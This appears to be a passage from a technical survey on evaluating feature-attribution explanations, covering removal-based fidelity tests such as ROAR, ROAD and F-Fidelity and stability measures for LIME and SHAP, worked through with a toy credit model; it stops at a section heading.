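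*Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) describes the same difficulty in attribution methods that themselves need a baseline. It describes a comparison of zero, noise, blur and other values that found none of them optimal. Practice in 2026 still varies. *Do Feature Attributions Need Generative Flows?* (2026) uses only the mean colour of the data set, *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* (2026) tests with two kinds of replacement, and *Learn to Rank* averages over black, mean and blur. An average depends less on any one choice, but it can hide a reversal that separate results would show.

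### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues' remedy is ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). The tester uses the explanation method to rank the pixels of every picture in the training and test sets, then replaces the top-ranked share with the mean colour. The tester then trains a new network from scratch on the altered training pictures and measures its accuracy on the altered test pictures. Lower accuracy indicates a better explanation method. Because the new network is trained on altered pictures, the altered test pictures resemble its training data.

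"A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks" applied ROAR to 18 versions of attribution methods on three collections of photographs, removing between 10% and 90% of the pixels and training five networks for each condition. Plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation (a gradient method that blocks negative signals) all did worse than random removal at every level, and no better than a filter that marks edges without using the model. Averaging the scores over noisy copies of each image with SmoothGrad did not help. Two variants did far better than random removal. These were SmoothGrad-Squared, which squares the gradient-based scores before averaging them, and VarGrad, which takes their variance.

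Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that ROAR tests a different model from the one that the method explained. They argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original model too. This is reasonable, but if accuracy does not fall, the original model may still have relied on the removed pixels while the retrained model learned to use something else.

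Redundant features make this likely. Suppose a lender's model uses only high income, and in the records high income and long employment always occur together. An explanation that names income is correct. But when the tester deletes income and retrains, the new model uses employment and is just as accurate, so the correct explanation scores poorly. On the same records, ROAR would also show no loss for the credit model, which accepts either feature, until both were removed. Hooker and colleagues recommend testing at several levels of removal and looking for a sudden drop in accuracy. Such a drop reveals redundancy in the data, but not which of the redundant features the original model used.

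ROAR is thus closer to a test of the data than of the model. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) makes the related point that the class information left in the altered data determines the accuracy a retrained model can reach. Shanklin and colleagues leave ROAR out of their framework for comparing fidelity tests because it changes the model.

### Training the model on masked inputs

Hase and colleagues prepare the model for removal tests during training, so they don't have to test a substitute model. They add a second copy of each text to the batch, with the same label but with words masked at random so that only 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% remain. They then use the same model for the real task, explain its predictions and run the removal tests on it.

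This lowered accuracy by an average of 0.7 percentage points across six text data sets. It made the models up to 22.9 points more accurate on texts with missing words and almost eliminated the differences between ways of removing words. *Faithfulness Measurable Masked Language Models* (2023) used a similar method with RoBERTa on 16 data sets and found no loss of performance. It also used a statistical test to check that masked texts were no longer out-of-distribution.

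Explanations often scored worse on the specially trained models. Comprehensiveness is the fall in a model's confidence when an explanation's top words are removed. For LIME's explanations, it dropped from 52 to 36 percentage points on a set of yes/no questions and from 34 to 22 on a fact-checking task. Hase and colleagues conclude that unrealistic inputs had made high scores easier to get. This is probably part of the reason, but training with missing words may also teach a model to rely on more of the text, so that removing a few words really does matter less.

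The main limitation of this remedy is that it requires retraining the model, which not everyone can do. Some test inputs could also still be unusual, because the training masks words at random, while an explanation removes a selected set, such as all the emotional words in a review. Hase and colleagues do not claim to have entirely removed the influence of the random starting weights.

### Information in the shape of the gaps

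Retraining introduces another problem, because the gaps can reveal the answer. Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022), in *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, give the example of a classifier that decides whether an object is on the left or the right of a picture. A good explanation marks the object, so the tester removes it. A retrained network can then answer correctly from the position of the hole. Accuracy stays high, so the good explanation gets a bad score.

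To see whether this happens with real pictures, they trained a network to classify images from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, using only the black-and-white masks that recorded which pixels an explanation had selected. It reached almost 80% accuracy with the masks from one explanation method, compared with about 85% for a network that saw the full pictures. A second network could tell almost perfectly which pixels a tester had filled with a fixed colour, so a retrained classifier could recover the mask too.

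Their remedy, ROAD (RemOve And Debias), makes the gaps harder to see. It replaces each missing pixel with a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

x(i, j) = (1/6)·(sum of the four direct neighbours) + (1/12)·(sum of the four diagonal neighbours)

When neighbouring pixels are also missing, the equations depend on one another, so ROAD solves them together. It then adds a little noise so that a network cannot learn to recognise the averaging.

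Rong and colleagues ranked eight attribution methods twice, once by removing the most important pixels first and once by removing the least important first. They compared the two rankings using Spearman's correlation, which has the same scale as Kendall's.

| Comparison of rankings | Fixed colour | Noisy interpolation |
|---|---|---|
| Most important first against least important first, with retraining | −0.01 | 0.61 |
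| Most important first against least important first, without retraining | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| With against without retraining, most important first | 0.15 | 0.84 |
| With against without retraining, least important first | 0.09 | 0.94 |

Retraining now made little difference to the rankings, so ROAD omits it. Scoring one explanation method took 33 seconds with ROAD, compared with 65 minutes with ROAR on the same computer.

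Filling removed pixels by noisy interpolation instead of with a fixed colour also changed the ranking of the methods. When the most important pixels were removed first and the model was retrained, SmoothGrad was the worst of four versions of integrated gradients with the fixed colour but the best with noisy interpolation. Hooker and colleagues had found that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did better than SmoothGrad, so the benefit they reported from squaring may partly reflect information in the masks. The evidence is not conclusive, because these rankings come from CIFAR-10, which Hooker's team did not use.

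ROAD also has faults. Agreement between two removal orders shows that a ranking is consistent, but not that it is correct. The two orders still disagreed in some cases, and Rong and colleagues suggest that a method might be good at finding irrelevant pixels without being good at finding important ones. Interpolation also depends on neighbouring pixels being alike. The correlation between direct neighbours is 0.89 in CIFAR-10, but neighbouring columns in a loan file have no such relation, and averaging two words does not produce a word.

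### Random masks and a limit on removal

Zheng, Shirani and colleagues (2024), in *F-Fidelity*, combine masked training with a limit on how much the tester removes. They fine-tune a copy of the trained model on inputs with random parts missing, up to a share β of the input. Because these masks do not come from any explanation, their shape cannot leak the answer, and the same copy can be used to test every method being compared.

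The test then removes a random selection of the features that the explanation ranks highest. If an explanation names s features out of n, the share of them that the tester removes is

α⁺ = min(α, βn/s)

where α is the share the tester would otherwise choose. For a picture with 1,000 pixels, an explanation of 400 pixels, α = 0.5 and β = 0.1, the formula gives 0.25. The tester removes 100 pixels instead of 200 and so never goes beyond the amount that the model saw in training.

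To check whether the scores were right, Zheng and colleagues made progressively worse versions of explanations from established methods by adding noise. A good test should rank the versions by the amount of noise. In the table, which covers removal of important pixels, −1 is perfect and a positive number means the test tended to rate the noisier explanations as better. R-Fidelity is an earlier test that removes random parts of the explanation but does not train the model further. GradCAM is a heatmap method based on gradients in the network's later layers.

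| Pictures and original explanation | Plain removal | ROAR | R-Fidelity | F-Fidelity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.68 | −0.66 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| CIFAR-100, GradCAM | 0.81 | 0.99 | 0.20 | −0.60 |
| Tiny ImageNet, SmoothGrad-Squared | −0.69 | −0.83 | −1.00 | −1.00 |
| Tiny ImageNet, GradCAM | −0.97 | 0.63 | −1.00 | −1.00 |

ROAR's 0.99 means it ranked the GradCAM versions almost exactly backwards. R-Fidelity matches F-Fidelity in three of the four rows, so partial removal accounts for much of the improvement, but the extra training matters in the hardest case. On short film reviews, plain removal already ranked the versions perfectly, so F-Fidelity could not improve on it.

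These experiments assume that the original explanation was good and that noise always makes it worse. Telling a sound explanation from a noisy copy is also easier than choosing between two serious methods. The tester still queries an altered copy of the model, though this copy is much closer to the original than ROAR's retrained networks are.

Explanations can also differ in how much text a test removes when it removes words in proportion to their attributions, since a method that gives high scores to many words causes more of the text to be lost. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) corrects scores for the expected loss of information, so that language-model explanations can be compared even when their attributions are spread differently. This correction doesn't make the damaged text look natural.

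### Tests that repeat the explanation method

A more realistic baseline does not help if the test and the explanation method make the same calculation. *A Comparative Study of Importance Attribution to Columns in Deep Learning* shows how this can happen with relational databases. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues compared four ways of scoring how important columns are to neural networks that use several linked tables to predict outcomes, such as whether a clinical trial will succeed or where a racing driver will finish.

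Three of the methods, single-column ablation and two approximations of Shapley values, remove columns by replacing numbers and text with the mean, dates with the median and categories with the most common value. The fourth, mask learning, searches for a small set of columns that together preserve the prediction, and blends each value with one from a randomly chosen row. The fidelity test uses the same replacements as the first three methods. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues state this but do not discuss how it might favour those methods.

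For a single column, ablation and the fidelity test overlap completely because both measure the average absolute change in the predictions after replacing that column. The overlap was also complete for one-at-a-time removal in the credit model. If ablation and the test use the same rows, no other method's top-ranked column can score higher than ablation's. The Shapley approximations average the effects of many such removals, so they have a similar but smaller advantage.

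The three removal methods often had similar fidelity, while mask learning did worse. Mask learning may have found worse columns, but it may also have scored worse because it was not optimised for the kind of removal used in the test. Repeating the test with values from random rows would help to separate these possibilities. This second test would favour mask learning, so a fair report would include both sets of results.

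The study's practical advice depends less on the fidelity test. Levi-Yosefi and colleagues suggest that single-column ablation can often replace Shapley values because the two produce similar rankings. Ablation also ran a median of 9.3 times faster than Kernel SHAP. They also found that methods with similar fidelity can give different explanations. In one task, Kernel SHAP and mask learning had almost the same fidelity for the top 20% of columns, but their rankings had a similarity of only 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1.

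Some methods optimise the test score directly. *For Those Who Believe in Faithfulness* searches for rankings with good insertion and deletion curves, then uses those curves as its main measure of success. Hase and colleagues defend direct optimisation for models trained on masked inputs because, they argue, the score then measures what people want to know. If they are right, optimising the score is as reasonable as training a classifier to be accurate. A high score still shows only that the search worked, so independent evidence has to come from a test that the search did not use.

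### Randomising the model

The parameter-randomisation test, which Adebayo and colleagues introduced in 2018, checks fidelity without needing a baseline value. The tester explains a prediction, replaces some or all of the network's learned weights with random ones, and explains the prediction again. If the explanation stays the same, it cannot depend on the learned values of those weights. An edge filter, for example, fails the test because it doesn't use the model at all.

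Failing the test can reveal a bad method, but passing is much weaker evidence and doesn't show that a method identifies the right features. A heatmap of random numbers passes because it changes every time, even though it contains no information about the model.

In *Evaluating Explainability*, Lago, Zamzmi and colleagues (2025) at the US Food and Drug Administration combined randomisation with removal in a framework for medical devices. The framework assesses an explanation's consistency, plausibility (agreement with expert knowledge), fidelity and usefulness to doctors, in that order. Their case study used 150 synthetic mammograms, half of which contained a lesion, and a neural network trained to detect lesions.

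Lago and colleagues compared two kinds of heatmap. Ablation CAM switches off parts of the network and records how the prediction changes. Eigen CAM displays the main pattern in the network's internal activity, whether or not that pattern affects the prediction. For each, they randomised layers of the network and, in a separate test, masked the region that the heatmap marked most strongly. They then measured how similar the new heatmap was to the old one and how accurate the network remained.

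Both kinds of heatmap changed, but Ablation CAM's changed more consistently across the three measures of similarity. Masking the region that Ablation CAM marked also reduced the network's accuracy, while masking Eigen CAM's region left accuracy largely intact. Lago and colleagues concluded that Ablation CAM had higher fidelity and that testers need to measure both similarity and accuracy. Measuring similarity alone would show that both heatmaps had reacted to the changes, and measuring accuracy alone would make both methods look good in the randomisation test.

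Accuracy could not have separated the methods in the randomisation test, because scrambling a network damages it whichever heatmap method is used. The useful evidence comes from masking, but that test needed a control. Lago and colleagues do not report masking a random region of the same size, so part of Ablation CAM's effect could arise because a mammogram with a piece missing is an unrealistic input.

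Their interpretation of one example is also hard to accept. After masking, the network's prediction stayed the same but the heatmap changed a lot, and they take this as a sign of higher fidelity. If the masked region had driven the prediction, removing it should have changed the prediction, unless other parts of the image carried the same information. The new heatmap shows only that the explanation method responded to the altered image.

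Lago and colleagues' framework checks plausibility before fidelity, which creates a different risk. They describe a flawed classifier that separates sick from healthy patients by using patient information in the background of the image. A heatmap that correctly marked this background could fail the plausibility check, and the developers might discard the explanation that revealed the fault before anyone tested its fidelity.

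## Stability over repeated runs

Many methods give a different explanation when run again on the same prediction. A lender could give a refused applicant one list of reasons on Monday and a different list on Tuesday, although neither the application nor the model had changed. A fidelity test does not detect this variation because it scores one explanation at a time. Testers measure stability over repeated runs by repeating the method and comparing the results.

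### Why the results vary

LIME's coefficients vary slightly between runs because each one draws a new random sample. When two features are about equally important, a slight change is enough to swap their order. In *S-LIME*, Zhou, Hooker and Wang (2021) demonstrate this with the linear, noise-free formula x₁ + 0.75x₂ + 0.7x₃. They randomly sampled 1,000 points from it and applied the lasso, the regression that LIME uses to select features. In about a fifth of the runs, the lasso picked x₃ before x₂.

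Shapley values are deterministic by definition, but Kernel SHAP often has to estimate them from a sample of feature combinations. Amparore and colleagues note that, for F features, the official software evaluates at most 2F + 2¹¹ combinations by default. This covers every combination of up to 11 features, so SHAP would explain the credit model the same way on every run. With 30 features, the software evaluates only about 2,100 of more than a billion combinations.

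### The average Jaccard coefficient

The usual test has three steps. The tester runs the method m times on one input, keeps the k highest-ranked features from each run, and calculates the Jaccard coefficient for every pair of runs:

J(S, T) = |S ∩ T| / |S ∪ T|

The Jaccard similarity of two feature sets is the number of features in both sets divided by the number in at least one of them. It is 1 for identical sets and 0 for sets with nothing in common. The stability score for m runs is the average similarity over all m(m − 1)/2 pairs of runs. LEAF includes this score under the name "reiteration similarity".

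In the credit model, "no arrears" (C) has a Shapley value of 0.25, while high income (A) and long employment (B) tie at 0.20. If a method estimates these values by sampling, with errors just large enough to break the tie at random, its top two features are {C, A} in half of the runs and {C, B} in the other half. Two runs that differ share one feature out of three, so their Jaccard coefficient is 1/3. In the long run, half of all pairs agree and half differ, so the average is 2/3. With the top three features (k = 3), every run returns {A, B, C} and the average is 1.

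| Features kept (k) | Average Jaccard, tie broken at random | Average Jaccard, features picked at random |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0.46 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.68 |

The same runs look perfectly stable or rather unstable depending on k, so reporting only k = 3 would hide the tie. The last column shows that a method choosing features at random would score 0.20 with one feature and 0.68 with four, so a score of 0.68 can come from a fairly stable method or from random choice, depending on k.

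The coefficient also does not depend on the order, sign or size of the attributions. If one run gave income +0.20 and another gave it −0.20, both sets would still contain income and the runs would count as agreeing. Replacing income with employment lowers the coefficient as much as replacing it with city living, although income and employment are interchangeable in the model and city living has no effect.

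### Results for LIME and SHAP

Amparore and colleagues ran LIME and SHAP 50 times each to explain a random forest's prediction of one person's caffeine use from ten features, keeping four features in each explanation. SHAP returned the same four every time, but LIME did not. They then repeated the test on 100 inputs from each of four data sets, with six kinds of classifier. SHAP was slightly more stable on average, but both methods gave very unstable explanations for some inputs. SHAP was also no longer perfectly stable on the three data sets with 15, 30 and 279 features, where it had to sample combinations of features. Amparore and colleagues concluded that SHAP is more stable than LIME only on data with few features.

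The small neural network and the support vector machine, whose surrogates had the lowest adherence, also had the least stable explanations. On the heart-risk data, stability tended to fall as the networks got larger, though not steadily. Stability differed little between the network's correct and incorrect predictions.

On the caffeine data, LIME's explanations were more stable when they kept more features. Some of that improvement must be due to chance, because the average Jaccard coefficient of two random feature sets rises from 0.27 to 0.67 when each set grows from four to eight of the ten features.

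In *DLIME*, Zafar and Khan (2019) tested LIME on three medical data sets. For each data set and model, they explained the prediction for one randomly chosen patient ten times. They report the Jaccard distance, 1 − J, which is converted back to J in the table.

| Data set | LIME on a random forest | LIME on a neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Breast cancer | 0.91 | 0.42 |
| Liver disease | 0.82 | 0.45 |
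| Hepatitis | 0.84 | 0.61 |

Both models were more than 90% accurate on every data set, so a doctor could not have guessed from their accuracy that one would be so much harder to explain consistently. One patient per data set is weak evidence, but the result agrees with what Amparore and colleagues found for neural networks.

Zhou and colleagues calculated the coefficient separately for each k from 1 to 5, which recovers some information about order. They ran LIME 20 times on one case from a breast cancer data set with 30 features. The averages were 0.61 for the top feature, 1.0 for the top two, 1.0 for the top three, 0.66 for the top four and 0.59 for the top five. The same two features swapped first and second place between runs, and several others alternated in fourth and fifth. Calculating the coefficient only at k = 2 or k = 3 would have missed both changes.

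### Corrections from research on feature selection

Statisticians had already faced these problems when selecting a few useful features out of thousands, such as genes that might predict a disease. The same arithmetic applies to LIME, although its selections vary because of its random draws, while theirs usually vary because the data sample changes.

The best-known correction for chance comes from Kuncheva, in *A Stability Index for Feature Selection*. For two sets of k features that share r of them, out of n features in all, her index is

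I = (r·n − k²) / (k·(n − k))

The index is 0 when two sets share k²/n features, the average overlap between random sets, and 1 when the sets are identical. In the credit model with k = 2, runs that agree score 1 and runs that differ score 1/6, so the long-run average is 0.58. Random picks average 0 for any k below n, so 0.58 is 58% of the way from chance to perfect agreement. According to *A Hybrid Ensemble Feature Selection Design for Candidate Biomarkers Discovery* (2021), Kuncheva regarded values above 0.5 as high.

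Nogueira, Sechidis and Brown (2018), in *On the Stability of Feature Selection Algorithms*, checked 15 published measures against five properties. A good measure should

- be defined for sets of any size, including sets of different sizes;
- fall whenever the selection of features becomes more variable;
- stay between fixed limits;
- reach its maximum when all the sets are identical, and only then;
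- have the same expected value for random selection whatever the size of the sets.

None of the 15 stability measures had all five properties. The Jaccard coefficient lacks only the correction for chance, and Kuncheva's index lacks only the ability to handle feature sets of different sizes. That ability matters for methods that choose their own number of features.

Nogueira and colleagues therefore propose a measure based on how often each feature appears:

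Φ = 1 − [ (1/n) Σ s_f² ] / [ (k̄/n)·(1 − k̄/n) ]

where s_f² = m/(m − 1) · p_f·(1 − p_f), p_f is the share of the m runs that select feature f, and k̄ is the average size of the sets. A feature that every run selects, or none does, has a variance s_f² of zero. The denominator is the variance that random selection would produce. When all the sets have the same size, Φ equals Kuncheva's index. In the credit model, income and employment each have a long-run variance of 0.25 and the other features have none, so Φ = 1 − 0.10/0.24, which is 0.58 again.

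The measure also has an approximate confidence interval, which few reports of stability include. Suppose ten runs on the credit model select income seven times and employment three times. Φ is then 0.61, with a 95% interval from 0.42 to 0.80. Nogueira and colleagues borrow a scale from research on agreement between raters, on which values below 0.40 are poor and values above 0.75 are excellent. Ten runs, the number that Zafar and Khan used, could therefore leave a tester unsure whether stability was barely acceptable or excellent.

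A tester can account for order by averaging a rank correlation, such as Kendall's, over all pairs of runs. Two complete rankings of the credit features that differ only in the order of income and employment have a correlation of 0.8, so the long-run average is 0.9. However, Kendall's correlation gives swaps at the bottom of the list the same weight as swaps at the top, and most users read only the top. Amparore and colleagues mention rank- or weight-based measures as a possible extension of LEAF. *An information theoretic approach to quantify the stability of feature selection* (2024) develops a measure that applies to both rankings and sets.

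Bommert and Rahnenführer (2020), in *Adjusted Measures for Feature Selection Stability for Data Sets with Similar Features*, account for interchangeable features. They pair a feature found only in one set with a feature found only in the other if their similarity exceeds a threshold, using each feature in at most one pair. They then add the number of pairs to the overlap before correcting for chance. If high income and long employment always went together in the lender's records, {C, A} and {C, B} would count as identical and the credit model's stability would rise to 1.

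This correction suits feature selection better than explanation because it depends on similarity in the data, and a model can treat features as substitutes even when they are dissimilar in the data. If the records contained each of the 32 possible profiles equally often, income and employment would be unrelated and would get no adjustment, although the model gives the full 0.40 for either one. The opposite error would be worse. If the model used only income but the two features always went together in the records, the adjusted score would treat an explanation that falsely named employment as equivalent to the true one.

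### Separate scores for features and coefficients

*Statistical stability indices for LIME* (Visani, Bagli and colleagues, 2020) uses one index for the choice of features and another for their coefficients. The Variables Stability Index (VSI) is the average of |S ∩ T| / k over all pairs of runs. In the credit model with k = 2, runs that differ share one of their two features, so the VSI is 0.75, whereas the average Jaccard coefficient was 0.67. The VSI is easier to interpret because it is the share of one list that a user can expect to see again in the next. Like the Jaccard coefficient, it is not corrected for chance. Random lists have an average VSI of k/n, which is 0.4 for two features out of five and 0.8 for four out of five.

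The Coefficients Stability Index (CSI) uses the numbers that the Jaccard coefficient discards. For each feature, the tester takes the runs that selected it and calculates a 95% confidence interval for its coefficient in each run:

coefficient ± 1.96 × standard error

For each feature, the tester then finds the share of pairs of runs whose intervals overlap, and averages these shares over the features. Because the index compares only runs that include a feature, it can be perfect when the VSI is not. For example, all the intervals for income's coefficient might overlap even though half of the runs leave income out.

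A high CSI does not necessarily mean that LIME's coefficients are stable, because wide intervals overlap easily. Repeated runs with the same settings estimate much the same coefficients, so if the intervals were accurate, two runs would overlap about 99% of the time, however noisy they were. A low CSI therefore suggests that the intervals are too narrow. The formula that Visani and colleagues use can cause this because it treats every sampled point as a full observation, although LIME gives distant points almost no weight. If only a tenth of the points carried any weight, the intervals would be about a third of the proper width and two runs would overlap only 62% of the time. The index still detects settings that leave LIME with too few useful points, but it does not directly measure how much the coefficients vary.

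Visani and colleagues tested both indices on records of 56,311 loans from several Italian financial institutions, 3% of which went to bad payers. They trained gradient-boosted trees on 20 features, then ran LIME ten times, with seven features per run, to explain why the model had classed one customer as a good payer. With suitable settings, both indices were high, and the explanation emphasised the customer's credit bureau score and the absence of missed instalments in the past year. With a badly chosen width and ridge penalty (a term in LIME's regression that discourages large coefficients), the ten runs gave very different explanations of the same customer. For comparison, random lists of seven features out of 20 would have a VSI of 35%. Calculating the indices took only 10 to 12 seconds on a laptop.

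### Trading adherence for stability

The width of the neighbourhood has opposite effects on stability and adherence. Widening it spreads out the sampled points, which fixes the slope of the fitted line more precisely, so the coefficients vary less between runs. But a straight line follows a curved model less closely over a wider range, so R², the measure of adherence, tends to fall.

Visani, Bagli and Chesani (2020), in *OptiLIME*, demonstrated this with a single input. They took 20 points from the curve y = x·sin(x) + 10, fitted a fifth-degree polynomial to them as the model to be explained, and ran LIME at many widths. As the neighbourhood widened, the CSI rose and R² fell, apart from some random scatter. (They dropped LIME's ridge penalty because it distorted the fit badly at small widths. Such a penalty helps with noisy data, and the points that LIME samples contain no noise, since their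 values come directly from the model.)

With OptiLIME, the user sets a target for R² and the program looks for the widest neighbourhood that reaches it. Each width's score is R² when R² is at or below the target and 2·target − R² when it is above, so the score is highest where R² equals the target. Since R² varies a little from run to run, the program searches with Bayesian optimisation, which suits noisy functions. On the curve, with a target of 0.9, it tried 20 random widths and then 40 chosen by the optimiser, and selected a width of about 0.3.

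The medical test used boosted trees to predict the risk of death over twenty years from NHANES I, an American health survey with 79 features for 14,407 people. Visani and colleagues explained the predictions for two randomly chosen people, again with a target R² of 0.9. According to the explanations, another year of age would add 3.56 to the risk score of the person aged 65 but only 0.79 to that of the person aged 49. The younger person's explanation needed a narrower neighbourhood to reach the target and was less stable on both indices, probably because the model curves more sharply near that person. Making that explanation more stable would require accepting a lower R².

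Showing users this trade-off is useful, but a target for R² does not ensure a good explanation. In the credit model, R² is lower at σ = 1 than in the widest neighbourhood, so it does not fall steadily with width. A target of 0.9 gives a width of about 0.59, where the coefficients are 0.25 for "no arrears", 0.10 for home ownership, and about 0.02 each for income and employment. With enough samples, "no arrears" and home ownership would be the top two features in every run. This explanation meets the target and is almost perfectly stable, but it nearly omits the largest term in the model. A target of 0.75 would allow the widest neighbourhood, but income and employment tie there, so the top two features are unstable.

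### Better sampling

S-LIME keeps the user's width and increases the number of samples until the selection of features settles. The lasso adds features one at a time, each time choosing the one most strongly correlated with whatever the formula has not yet explained. At each step, S-LIME compares the best candidate's correlation, c₁, with the runner-up's, c₂, and accepts the best only if

c₁ − c₂ > Z·√(2σ²/n)

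where n is the number of samples, σ² measures how much the difference varies from sample to sample, and Z is set by the confidence level. The factor of 2 is there because the same order has to appear in a new random sample as well as in the current one. If the gap is too small, S-LIME estimates how many samples it would need, draws them and starts again. For example, if 1,000 samples gave a p-value of 0.2 and the user wanted 0.05, it would ask for about 3,800.

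Zhou and colleagues tested this on 50 cases of suspected breast cancer and on 50 intensive-care patients. For the intensive-care patients, a neural network predicted sepsis from 600 features, made up of 25 measurements at each of 24 times. The table gives average Jaccard coefficients over 20 runs.

| Features kept | Breast cancer: LIME | Breast cancer: S-LIME | Sepsis: LIME | Sepsis: S-LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|
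| 1 | 0.90 | 0.98 | 0.54 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.43 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.82 | 0.92 | 0.37 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.96 | 0.35 | 0.90 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.99 |

LIME's 0.34 for sepsis is roughly the score for two five-feature lists that share two or three features. S-LIME did far better, but it could draw up to 100,000 samples per patient, while LIME had 1,000. Zhou and colleagues do not report a score for LIME with 100,000 samples, so the table does not show how much the statistical test helps beyond the larger sample.

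No number of samples can separate features that are exactly equal in importance. In the credit model, S-LIME would keep drawing more samples to decide between income and employment until it reached the user's limit, and would then pick one by chance. But if S-LIME reaches the limit, the user knows not to trust the order of those features.

*GLIME* (Tan, Tian and Li, 2023) attributes LIME's instability to the weights that LIME gives its samples. To explain a photograph, LIME switches each patch off with a probability of one half. At its default width for images, σ = 0.25, a picture that lacks a single patch has a weight of about 10⁻⁷. If the photograph has 20 patches, a picture that lacks half of them has a weight of about 10⁻⁷⁰. Almost every sample lacks several patches and therefore has very little influence on the regression. The ridge penalty then dominates and pushes all the coefficients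 towards zero, so small random variations determine their order. On 100 ImageNet photographs, the average Jaccard coefficient for LIME's top 20 patches was about 0.4 even with more than 2,000 samples.

Tan and colleagues found that LIME's R² was close to zero at small kernel widths, while Visani and colleagues found in OptiLIME that it was highest there. The results probably differ because OptiLIME leaves out the ridge penalty.

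GLIME draws samples close to the original and gives them equal weight. GLIME-Binomial keeps each patch with probability 1/(1 + e^(−1/σ²)), which reproduces LIME's weighting exactly, so the two methods would agree if both had unlimited samples. GLIME-Gauss adds random noise to the picture, so it explains how the model responds to slight changes in the pixels rather than to the removal of patches. Tan and colleagues report that both versions gave stable explanations at the default width with only 200 to 400 samples.

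At σ = 0.25, GLIME-Binomial's formula removes a patch about once in nine million draws. With 400 samples of a picture that has 40 patches, there are only 16,000 draws, so almost certainly every sample would be the unaltered photograph. A regression on identical pictures gives the same answer every time, but it cannot tell one patch from another. If the experiment followed the formula, the high stability at this width is not evidence that the method finds the right patches. Larger widths give a fairer test, since GLIME-Binomial removes 27% of the patches at σ = 1. LIME was more stable at larger widths too, but it still needed more samples than GLIME-Binomial to reach the same stability.

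S-LIME uses extra computation to achieve stability, so GLIME is more efficient when its sampling works as intended. However, S-LIME checks each choice of feature as it goes, and its test could also be applied to samples drawn with GLIME's method.

### Perfectly stable and wrong

A method with no random step scores 1 on every measure of repeated runs. One-at-a-time removal, for example, leaves income and employment out of the explanation for the credit applicant every time. Fixing the random seed also makes ordinary LIME perfectly stable, because it then draws the same sample on each run. This does not make the explanation more accurate, and it hides the disagreement between runs that would have revealed a tie. Visani and colleagues acknowledge that their own indices measure whether LIME's runs agree with one another, not whether they are close to the model.

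DLIME, the deterministic version of LIME that Zafar and Khan proposed, has the same weakness. It sorts the training data into clusters, finds the training patient most similar to the one being explained, and fits a linear formula to everyone in that patient's cluster. Because the method is deterministic, its Jaccard distance was 0 in all six tests. But each data set had only two clusters, so if DLIME fits the model's predictions as described, all patients in a data set share two formulas. Zafar and Khan do not report how well those formulas matched the model, and both Visani and colleagues and Tan and colleagues warn that the match may be poor.

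The pseudocode in *DLIME* fits the linear formula to each training patient's distance from the patient being explained, whereas the text describes fitting it to the model's predictions. This is probably a slip, but a program that followed the pseudocode exactly would also be perfectly stable, even though it would never use the model's output.

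## Stability when the input or the trained model changes

An explanation method with no random step always gives the same explanation for the same input and model. That explanation may still change a great deal if one figure in a loan application changes slightly, or if the lender retrains the model on the same records. Testers therefore check whether one model's explanations are similar for similar inputs. They also check whether models that differ only in the randomness of their training get similar explanations for the same input. In either case, a change in the explanation can be correct, because the behavior it describes may have changed too.

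### Measuring sensitivity to the input

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, proposed the local Lipschitz estimate, which is the largest change in the explanation per unit of change in the input:

L(x) = max ‖φ(x) − φ(x′)‖ / ‖x − x′‖, over all x′ within a distance ε of x

Here φ(x) is the list of attributions for input x, and the double bars stand for straight-line distance. To search for the worst neighbour x′, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola used Bayesian optimisation with a budget of 200 explanations per input, or 40 for LIME and SHAP, which are slower. Categorical data can't change by tiny amounts, so there they compared x only with nearby inputs in the test set. They set no threshold for a good value and used the estimate only to compare methods.

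Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, the paper that also introduced infidelity, left out the division. Their maximum sensitivity is

max ‖φ(x′) − φ(x)‖, over all x′ within a distance r of x

This measure stays finite even where an explanation jumps abruptly, whereas the Lipschitz ratio can grow without limit there. A tester can estimate the measure from randomly chosen neighbours, but the estimate may be too low because the sample can miss the worst one.

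Agarwal, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Stability for Attribution-based Explanations*, argued that a network can put two similar inputs in the same class by different internal routes, and that their explanations should then differ. Their relative stability is

max ‖(φ(x) − φ(x′)) / φ(x)‖ / max(change, ε_min), over neighbours x′ in the same predicted class

Dividing by φ(x) feature by feature gives proportional changes, so methods with different scales can be compared. "Change" is the relative change in the input or in the model's internal representation (such as the activity of a hidden layer), or the change in the model's output. The small constant ε_min prevents division by zero. Despite the name, a higher score means a less stable explanation, as with the other two measures.

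In the credit model, the applicant with all five features scores 0.85 and has Shapley values of (0.20, 0.20, 0.25, 0.10, 0). An otherwise identical applicant without long employment also scores 0.85, because high income alone adds the full 0.40. But the second applicant's Shapley values are (0.40, 0, 0.25, 0.10, 0), a distance of √(0.20² + 0.20²), or 0.28, from the first applicant's.

| Measure | Score for the applicant with all five features |
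|---|---|
| Lipschitz estimate, one feature changed | 0.28 |
| Maximum sensitivity, one feature changed | 0.28 |
| Maximum sensitivity, up to two features changed | 0.38 |
| Relative stability, by input | 1.41 |
| Relative stability, by output, with ε_min = 0.001 | 1,414 |

The relative scores leave out city living because they would have to divide by its attribution, which is zero. The last score is very large because the explanation changed but the output did not, so the denominator fell to ε_min. If the denominator were instead the change in the internal representation, the score would depend on the layer. The representation would change in a layer that stores income and employment separately, but not in one that stores only max(A, B).

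### Whether a stable explanation is a better one

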